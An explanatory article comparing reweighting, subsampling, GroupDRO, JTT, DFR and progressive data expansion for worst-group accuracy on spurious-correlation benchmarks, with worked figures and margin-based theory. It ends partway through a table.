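# Train-once and train-twice methods for group robustness: reweighting, subsampling and progressive data expansion compared

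## What is group robustness, and when does a method train once or twice?

Group robustness is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on every subgroup of its data, including subgroups too small to move its average score. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto ocean, lake and forest scenes from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The training set has 4,795 images, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

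Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. The other 240 are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, and its accuracy on both groups is 0%. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. If the misleading cue agrees with the label with probability α, a model that follows the cue has an average accuracy of α and a worst-group accuracy of zero, however close α is to 1.

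Real networks are less extreme. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 99.3% for landbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water, but 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. So the network had learned a good deal about birds, but the wrong background still lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The average accuracy, 97.3%, does not reveal this gap. The same failure can be dangerous outside the benchmarks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays.

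### Definitions

A spurious feature is an input property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the background in the Waterbirds dataset. A core feature is an input property that determines the label in every group, such as the appearance of the bird itself. A group is the set of all examples that share a class label $y$ and a value $s$ of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds, with two classes and two backgrounds, has four groups. Group labels record which group each example belongs to. They may exist for the training set, the validation set (held-out data for tuning the model) or both.

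Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Write $A_g$ for the model's test accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for the share of that group in the data. Then

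$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

Small groups have little weight in the ERM objective. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average training accuracy. The problem may not show up in training at all, because an overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example, can memorise the few examples in small groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, it reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% test accuracy in the worst one.

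The shares $p_g$ in the Waterbirds validation and test sets differ from those in the training set. Half of each class appears on each background, because otherwise the rare groups would have too few images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute average accuracy with the training set's proportions, and later papers commonly do the same. With the four group accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured, the training proportions give 97.3%, while a plain average over the test images would give about 86%. The classifier that uses only the background would score 95% with the training proportions and 50% with the plain average. Worst-group accuracy is the same under either convention.

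### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets.

- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to decide whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote them.
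- CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the training counts as follows.

| Dataset | Class | Training examples by spurious feature | | Class total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
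| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 | 3,682 |
| | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 | 1,113 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 | 138,503 |
| | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 | 24,267 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 | 68,656 |
| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 | 68,897 |
| | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 | 68,622 |
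| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 | 238,523 |
| | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 | 30,515 |

Kirichenko and colleagues print the counts in the Waterbirds row with "land" and "water" swapped throughout, as does *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), so waterbirds appear to be the common class in both papers. There are also variants of the data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a Waterbirds split with 3,486 landbirds on land and a skewed validation set, which has 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133 and so makes tuning for the worst group noisier.

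Even the standard splits contain few examples of the groups that determine worst-group accuracy. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues estimate that the small group size alone gives their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues note, and researchers normally leave them in so that their results stay comparable.

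Researchers score CivilComments in two ways. The four-group version divides each of the two classes by whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion). The 16-group version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, and has one group for each pairing of an identity with a class. These groups overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none.

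On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues use four groups, while Kirichenko and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report the minimum over 16. Liu and colleagues train one of their comparison methods on four groups, because it cannot handle overlapping ones, but score it on 16. Either score can be the lower one, because the 16-group minimum isolates the worst identity, which the four-group score averages with the others, while only the four-group score includes toxic comments that mention no identity. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set of groups was used.

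### Class imbalance is not group imbalance

A dataset has class imbalance when some labels are rarer than others, and group imbalance when some combinations of label and spurious feature are rarer than others. Three of the four datasets have both. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.8 to 1 in CivilComments. In the fourth, MultiNLI, the three classes are within half a percent of each other in size, but the largest group is 44 times as big as the smallest.

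Balancing the classes does not necessarily balance the groups. Randomly removing landbirds from Waterbirds until the two classes are the same size still leaves about 95% of each class on its usual background, so a classifier that looks only at the background is still right about 95% of the time. If all four groups are the same size instead, that classifier is right half the time.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express this separation with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, where an attribute is something like the background, and write

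$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The last factor reflects class imbalance, and the middle one reflects the bias from the attribute. In Waterbirds, the class factor for "waterbird" is 0.23. If we ignore the middle factor's dependence on $x_{\text{core}}$, a water background multiplies the class factor by 0.950/0.259, or about 3.7, and a land background multiplies it by 0.050/0.741, or about 0.07. The background alone therefore moves the probability of "waterbird" from 23% up to 85% or down to 1.6%, before considering the bird's own features.

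The other datasets are much less like this, although they are all called spurious correlation benchmarks. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Because most women are still not blond, the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which ignores gender and is right 85% of the time. Likewise, the best rule based on identity mentions in CivilComments is to call every comment non-toxic. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but such pairs are rare, so a rule based on negation alone is right only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for always choosing the same class.

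Yang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their own measurements. They class Waterbirds and CelebA as showing spurious correlation, MultiNLI as showing only attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare), and CivilComments as showing both attribute and class imbalance. So there is no strong reason to expect one method to perform best on all four datasets.

### Sorting the methods by two questions

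The methods differ in how they give small groups more influence on training. They can be classified by whether they need group labels to fit the model and whether they need a second training stage. A train-once method produces its final model in a single training run, even if the data or example weights change during the run. A train-twice method trains one model, then uses the results to train a second model or retrain part of the first.

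GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) comes from Sagawa and colleagues, PDE (progressive data expansion) from Deng and colleagues, JTT (Just Train Twice) from Liu and colleagues, and DFR (deep feature reweighting) from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels to fit the model? | Second training stage? | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | Minimises the average loss over all examples |
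| Upweighting | Yes by group, no by class | No | Multiplies the loss on examples from small groups or classes |
| Subsampling | Yes by group, no by class | No | Removes examples before training until all groups or classes match the smallest |
| GroupDRO | Yes | No | Minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest |
| PDE | Yes | No | Starts on a group-balanced subset and adds the other data in small steps |
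| JTT | No | Yes | Trains a second model with the first model's training errors upweighted |
| DFR | Yes, for the last layer | Yes | Retrains only the last layer of an ERM model on group-balanced data |

Balanced sampling, which is closely related to upweighting, draws training batches so that each group or class appears equally often in expectation. Here, "reweighting" covers both methods because they make small groups count more without removing data. The terms vary between papers. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for balanced sampling alone. LaBonte and colleagues call balanced sampling "upsampling" and subsampling "subsetting". Sagawa and colleagues' "upweighting" baseline is in practice balanced sampling.

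Two placements in the table could be disputed. One is PDE, which is listed as train-once because it is a single run with a changing dataset. Deng and colleagues call it a "two-stage" algorithm, with a warm-up stage on balanced data and an expansion stage on growing data. But the expansion stage keeps the weights and the optimiser's momentum (its running record of past updates) from the warm-up, and no finished model is used to train a second one. Deng and colleagues also mark PDE as "train once" when they compare methods.

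DFR, by contrast, has a very small second stage. It discards the network's final layer and fits a new one, which amounts to logistic regression on features the network has already computed. DFR still counts as train-twice because its second stage requires an ERM model already trained on the full dataset.

In its main version, DFR takes its balanced data from the validation set, so the training set needs no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore list it as free of training group labels, while Deng and colleagues list it among the methods that require group information. Both are right, because the labels are validation labels and DFR uses them to fit parameters.

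A method marked "no" in the labels column may still need group labels for validation. JTT trains without them, but Liu and colleagues choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues select every method in their comparison this way, including ERM. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still picks the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy.

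"Train once" describes the algorithm and is a poor guide to the total amount of computation. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times, so a train-once method trained 250 times per dataset.

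## Why can discarding data work better than reweighting it?

Upweighting, balanced sampling and subsampling all give every group equal weight. In theory they minimise the same loss, but in practice they produce different networks. Subsampling can give the highest worst-group accuracy even though it discards most of the data.

### Three ways to balance the groups

Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $|G|$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the number of examples in group $g$. Upweighting multiplies the loss of every example in group $g$ by

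$$w_g = \frac{N}{|G|\, n_g}.$$

Balanced sampling draws examples with replacement, and each draw picks a given example of group $g$ with probability

$$q_g = \frac{1}{|G|\, n_g}.$$

Subsampling keeps $m = \min_g n_g$ random examples from every group, so ERM runs on only $|G|\,m$ examples.

These formulas give the following values for Waterbirds. The weight is also the average number of times balanced sampling draws each image in an epoch of 4,795 draws.

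| Group | Images | Weight per image | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 56 |

On Waterbirds, the largest weight used in reweighting is 62 times the smallest. Subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images (4.7%), and deletes 98% of the landbirds on land. It keeps 3.4% of CelebA, 4.4% of MultiNLI and 19% of the four-group version of CivilComments.

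To see that the objectives agree, write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss in group $g$. Upweighting minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\frac{N}{|G|\,n_g}\; n_g L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g L_g(\theta),$$

the plain average of the group losses. A balanced draw has an expected loss of $\sum_g n_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, which is the same quantity. A random subset of a group has an expected average loss of $L_g(\theta)$, so subsampling also gives this objective if we average over all the subsets it could have kept.

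Upweighting and balanced sampling differ in gradient noise. With upweighting and random mini-batches of 32, about 69% of batches contain no waterbird on land, and when one appears, its gradient is multiplied by 21.4. Balanced sampling puts an average of eight in each batch, but they are always drawn from the same 56 images.

A more important difference comes from training. The three objectives agree for any fixed $\theta$, but training fits $\theta$ to particular examples, and an overparameterised model can bring the loss on all of them close to zero. If every individual loss is zero, so is every weighted sum of them. The objective then no longer distinguishes between the many solutions that fit the data, and the optimiser determines which one the model reaches.

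### Why weights lose their effect

Logistic regression shows this most clearly. Take two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-z_i})$, where $z_i = y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i$ is positive if the classifier is right about example $i$. Suppose the data are separable, meaning some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly, and no regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters or early stopping, prevents a perfect fit.

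1. The loss has no minimum. Once $\theta$ classifies everything correctly, doubling it doubles every $z_i$ and lowers every loss. Gradient descent keeps increasing the length $R$ of $\theta$, and only the direction settles.
2. The examples nearest the boundary determine the direction. Write $z_i = R\,m_i$, where the margin $m_i$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$. For large $R$ the loss on an example is close to $e^{-R m_i}$, so the examples with the smallest margin account for nearly all of the total. The direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible:
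$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}} = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i.$$
3. Positive weights drop out. Since $w_i e^{-R m_i} = e^{-(R m_i - \log w_i)}$, a weight only shifts the exponent by $\log w_i$. Even the 62-fold ratio in Waterbirds amounts to a shift of 4.1, while $R\,m_i$ grows without limit.
4. Deletions need not drop out. The maximum-margin classifier depends on the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, and deleting one of them can move the boundary.

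In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. An example with weight 3 is equivalent to three copies of it, and copies do not move a maximum-margin boundary. They credit Soudry and colleagues (2018) with the convergence in step 2, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2020) with the extension to arbitrary positive weights.

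For example, if three negative examples lie at −5, −3 and −1 on a line and one positive example lies at 4, the maximum-margin boundary is at 1.5, halfway between the nearest opposite examples. Tripling the weight of the positive example does not move the boundary. Subsampling the negative class to one example puts it at 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which example is kept. So deleting data can change the classifier where reweighting cannot, although the change is not necessarily an improvement.

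Youbi Idrissi and colleagues make the same argument about support vectors and report a similar pattern in deep networks. They compared their best models overall with their best models trained without early stopping and with only the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). With regularisation restricted in this way, balanced sampling lost an average of 12 points of worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks, while subsampling lost 1.5. The best settings on Waterbirds fit the same pattern. Balanced sampling did best with a weight decay of 1 and three epochs of training, and subsampling with a weight decay of 0.01 and 175 epochs. Each subsampling epoch has only 224 images, but the full run still processed more than twice as many images as balanced sampling, counting repeats.

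### Why the solution relies on the background

The margin argument explains why reweighting reaches the same solution as ERM, but not why that solution fails on small groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to memorisation. A model memorises an example if it fits that example using peculiarities of the example that do not help on new data.

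They trained models of increasing size on the upweighted loss. For CelebA they used a ResNet10, a small image network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random projections of its features, and fitted unregularised logistic regression to the projections. Average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On CelebA the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks had no training error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds the best model used 90 projections and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for every model large enough to fit all the training data. The large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds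 on land in Waterbirds, although they had fitted every training example from those groups.

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each example has 100 very noisy measurements of the core feature and 100 much less noisy measurements of the spurious one. Small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%.

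A model that uses the spurious measurements can get almost all of the 2,700 majority examples right, but has to memorise the other 300. A model that uses the core measurements has to memorise about 480, because noise makes even the best rule based on them wrong about 16% of the time. If training favours solutions with less memorisation, it will favour the spurious measurements. Consistent with this account, larger models no longer had worse worst-group error when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious measurements with noise.

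Reweighting does not change these counts, because the model still has to fit each example once, whatever its weight. Subsampling leaves 600 examples, of which the spurious rule misclassifies 300 and the core rule about 95, so the core rule now requires less memorisation than the spurious one.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of pure noise features, which the model can use for memorising. Among all classifiers that fit the data with a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier corresponds to the one with the smallest parameter norm, and each memorised example adds to the norm. Let $n_{\min}$ be the number of minority examples, $n$ the total and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise features. For some positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$,

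$$\|\theta_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|\theta_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The bound on the left holds for some classifier that ignores the core feature, and the bound on the right holds for every classifier that ignores the spurious feature. If $n_{\min}$ is small enough relative to $n$, the spurious solution has the smaller norm. The theorem shows that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise features, which is worse than guessing, while a reweighted model without noise features can have a worst-group error below 1/4.

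The theorem's conditions are extreme, however. The minority groups together must have at least 100 examples but make up at most one in 2,001 of the total, so the dataset needs more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, the minority share is one in 20. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it occurs in practice comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, subsampling reversed the effect of size, so larger models had lower worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the best reweighted network, which was the narrowest one. Subsampling did not raise average error here, probably because the reweighted network had to be so small.

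### Weights that change during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in several settings, the argument also applies to GroupDRO and similar methods, which adjust the weights during training. They define generalised reweighting as any procedure that at step $t$ assigns weights $q_i^{(t)}$, which sum to one, and takes a step to reduce $\sum_i q_i^{(t)} \ell_i$. This definition covers ERM, upweighting and GroupDRO.

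The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, where each step has the form

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i.$$

Every training step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The example weights change the proportions of that combination but cannot add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, then from a given starting point training can reach exactly one set of parameters that fits all the labels. Any generalised reweighting method that brings the training error to zero from that starting point ends at those parameters.

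This also applies to balanced sampling, since each mini-batch effectively gives zero weight to every example outside it. It doesn't apply to subsampling, because the model never fits the deleted examples and can only combine the inputs that remain.

The other results extend the conclusion under further assumptions.

- If the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough, the training error does reach zero.
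- For fully connected networks with squared loss, predictions under reweighting and ERM become identical as the layers grow wider. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU.
- For logistic loss, linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. The proof does not carry over to unregularised wide networks, because their parameters grow without limit.
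- A penalty on large parameters helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit. With squared loss, if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions of a wide network differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theory with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and GroupDRO converged to the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a penalty of strength 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different parameters.

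It is debatable how much this tells us about a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, because the theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and that networks are very wide, so their internal features hardly change during training, unlike those of networks used in practice. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but cite two large benchmark studies in which these methods did not significantly beat ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping. On the four benchmarks here, the 12 points that balanced sampling lost without regularisation suggest that stopping early and penalising large parameters matter a great deal.

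### Changing the loss instead of the data

Wang and colleagues accept the margin argument but blame the loss function. In step 3 the weights vanish because logistic loss falls exponentially as $z$ grows. They propose a loss with a polynomial tail, which falls more slowly. Above a threshold $\beta$ it equals

$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{[z - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and below the threshold it can be an ordinary decreasing loss. For parameters of great length $R$, the weighted loss on example $i$ is now close to $R^{-\alpha}\, w_i / m_i^{\alpha}$. The factor $R^{-\alpha}$ is the same for every example, so it has no effect on the best direction, and training converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i / m_i^{\alpha}$. Examples with larger weights get larger margins, however long training lasts.

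Their error bounds concern class imbalance, with one class $\tau$ times as large as the other in the training data and the test data split evenly between them. For $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class, the test error tends to zero as the dataset grows if the classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe. For a 10-to-1 imbalance, a weight of $\tau^3$ is 1,000, whereas the usual correction is 10. The proof requires this larger weight to keep the gradients from the two classes balanced throughout training.

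The team tested the polynomial loss on a 2% sample of CelebA with spurious correlations, in which the smallest group had 33 images. They trained ResNet-50 networks until the networks fitted every example. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.1% both with and without weights. These two results also have identical standard errors, which may be a copying slip, but the average accuracies of 79.3% and 79.6% confirm that the weights made little difference. The polynomial loss with enlarged weights reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, and combining the loss with GroupDRO raised this to 66.5%.

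Subsampling with plain cross-entropy reached 72.1% with only 132 images. Its standard error was 8.6 points, so its lead over the GroupDRO combination could be chance, but it did at least as well as the more elaborate methods without a new loss or an exponent to tune. Wang and colleagues refute the claim that weights cannot work in overparameterised models, but their experiment gives little reason to choose weights over subsampling.

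### When the extremes of a large group distort the boundary

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give a different explanation in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*. Standard learning theory bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data. Deleting data allows more classifiers to fit, so the bound can only get worse and cannot explain why subsampling helps. The explanation therefore has to concern the particular classifier that training finds, which they take to be the maximum-margin one.

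Suppose that two classes have the same bell-shaped distribution on a line, one centred at $-\mu$ with $p$ examples and the other at $+\mu$ with only $m$. The ideal boundary is 0. The maximum-margin boundary lies midway between the largest value in the first class and the smallest in the second. The largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the boundary shifts towards the smaller class by about

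$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{2\log p} - \sqrt{2\log m}\right).$$

With $p$ = 3,498 and $m$ = 56, the sizes of the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds, the shift is about 0.6 standard deviations. Subsampling removes the shift by making the sizes equal. If the distributions are uniform, the extreme values of both classes lie close to fixed endpoints, so the boundary stays near 0 and there is almost no shift for subsampling to remove.

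When groups rather than classes are imbalanced, the imbalance tilts the boundary. Suppose one coordinate separates the labels, with group centres at $\pm\|\mu\|$, and the other separates the values of the spurious feature, with centres at $\pm\|\psi\|$. If the extremes of the large groups exceed those of the small groups by at least $2\|\psi\|$, plus an allowance for chance, ERM converges to the classifier it would learn without any minority examples, and subsampling has a lower worst-group error with high probability. If this difference becomes negligible compared with $\|\psi\|$, ERM converges to the ideal classifier, which ignores the spurious feature.

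The abstract attributes the benefit of subsampling to "heavy tails", which is misleading. The theorems cover distributions such as the Gaussian, which is light-tailed by the paper's own classification, but not heavy-tailed ones such as the Pareto. The benefit depends on whether a group's extremes keep spreading as the group grows or stop at a fixed endpoint.

The theorem also doesn't seem to explain the whole failure on Waterbirds, because it requires the spurious feature to be weak compared with the spread inside each group. In the paper's Gaussian example with the Waterbirds group sizes, this condition holds only if the classifier's weight on the spurious feature is below about 12% of its weight on the core feature. The account by Sagawa and colleagues instead requires a clear spurious feature with little noise, which seems to describe a photographic background better.

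Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested balancing on real images. They reduced the final features of a trained ResNet-50 from 2,048 dimensions to four and fitted a linear classifier to group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Histograms show that the features have tails, unlike a uniform distribution. The experiment confirms that balancing works in low dimensions, but it doesn't test whether the tails are the reason, because it has no comparison dataset without them.

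### What early stopping changes

Most of this theory describes training that continues until the model fits everything. Reweighting that stops earlier can work well, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because it resembles subsampling. Balanced sampling repeats the minority examples many times before it has gone through the majority. After $k$ draws from a majority of $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples, the expected number of different examples the model has seen is

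$$n_{\text{maj}}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n_{\text{maj}}}\right)^{k}\right).$$

They state that their best CelebA model stopped after three epochs and had seen only 44% of the majority examples. These figures are inconsistent with the formula, which gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three for the CelebA group counts. Their list of best settings also gives a different stopping point for this model, 6.2 epochs on average, by which time it would have seen 97%. The comparison below applies the formula to the largest group in each dataset, with as many draws per epoch as there are training examples.

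| Dataset | Epochs for the best balanced-sampling model | Share of largest group seen | Share of largest group kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% |
| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% |

The resemblance is therefore loose. The margin argument gives a simpler reason why early stopping helps. While the parameters are still small, a shift of $\log w_i$ is large compared with $R\,m_i$, so the weights still have an effect. In the CelebA experiment by Wang and colleagues, stopping early with weighted cross-entropy raised the average accuracy on a group-balanced test set from 79.3% to 84.9%, slightly more than the polynomial loss achieved when training ran to the end.

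A theorem from 2026 describes the early phase of ordinary ERM. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, consider very wide networks in which the spurious and core features have strengths $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$. As before, α is the share of examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

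then for some time after the start the expected prediction is right for every majority example and wrong for every minority example. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird. In a group-balanced dataset α is 0.5, the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. The theorem does not cover weighted training, but group weights also cancel the correlation between background and label in the very first gradient step. This fits what Youbi Idrissi and colleagues observed, that balanced sampling reaches its best worst-group accuracy early and then declines, while subsampling stays more stable.

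Regularisation can itself increase reliance on a spurious feature, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They study linear regression with a penalty on large parameters and no group weights. They measure reliance by replacing an example's core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, the reliance is zero on average. With a penalty it is generally not zero, and the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance. They also show that an overparameterised random-features model, the kind that Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds, behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty. The regularisation that keeps group weights effective can therefore increase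 reliance on the spurious feature in a model without such weights, which is a reason to choose its strength by worst-group accuracy instead of average loss.

### Choosing what to discard

Discarding data at random does not help. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds widens as a random subset shrinks. Fazla and Hashemi measured the worst-group accuracy of ERM with class weights on the same dataset. It was 81.2% with all the training data, 62.2% with a random tenth of it, and 92.7% with a tenth selected for group balance.

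Balancing groups normally requires group labels, but Fazla and Hashemi try to do it without them. They first train a model to depend on the spurious feature by giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples it already predicts well. They then train a second model, combining its output with that of the frozen first model, so that the second reduces the loss most by learning what the first missed. An example's average loss under the first model indicates how poorly the spurious feature predicts its label, and its average loss under the second indicates how difficult its core feature is. The algorithm selects examples with a high first loss, up to the size limit, and fills any remaining places from the others according to the second loss.

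ERM on the selected tenth of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, within a point of the result when the selection used group labels. On three other image benchmarks, the gains over ERM on the full data ranged from 6 to 27 points. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Only the final run uses 10% of the data, since the selection scores come from two models trained on the full dataset. The method saves computation if others reuse the selected subset.

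Other recent methods try to delete less data. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, 2024) estimate which training examples cause a model's failures on minority groups and remove only those, far fewer than balancing deletes. Shubham et al. (*An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution*, 2026) combine such estimates with a text description of the bias, which a vision-language model can help produce. They remove the harmful examples that match the description and report that both average and worst-group accuracy improve.

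## Does balancing classes suffice when groups are unlabelled?

When the training set has no group labels, upweighting, balanced sampling and subsampling can still equalise the classes. How much this helps a small group depends on the group's class and on how the network trains.

### How class balancing changes the groups

Class balancing changes the size of each class but not the mix of groups within it. Take $K$ classes and $N$ training examples, with $n_y$ examples in class $y$ and $n_g$ in one of its groups. Balancing the classes changes the group's share of training from $n_g/N$ to

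$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n_y} \;=\; \frac{N}{K\,n_y}\cdot\frac{n_g}{N}.$$

The share therefore grows if the class is smaller than average and shrinks if it is larger.

Waterbirds has a small group in each class, so balancing the classes lowers one group's share of the data and raises the other's. Subsampling cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Their share falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. All 56 waterbirds on land remain, and their share rises from 1.2% to 2.5%.

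In CelebA, the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Class subsampling keeps all 1,387 photographs of blond men and removes 114,236 photographs of people who are not blond. This raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, still far below the 25% that group balancing would give.

| Dataset | Largest group relative to smallest, original data | After class balancing | Data kept by class subsampling |
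|---|---|---|---|
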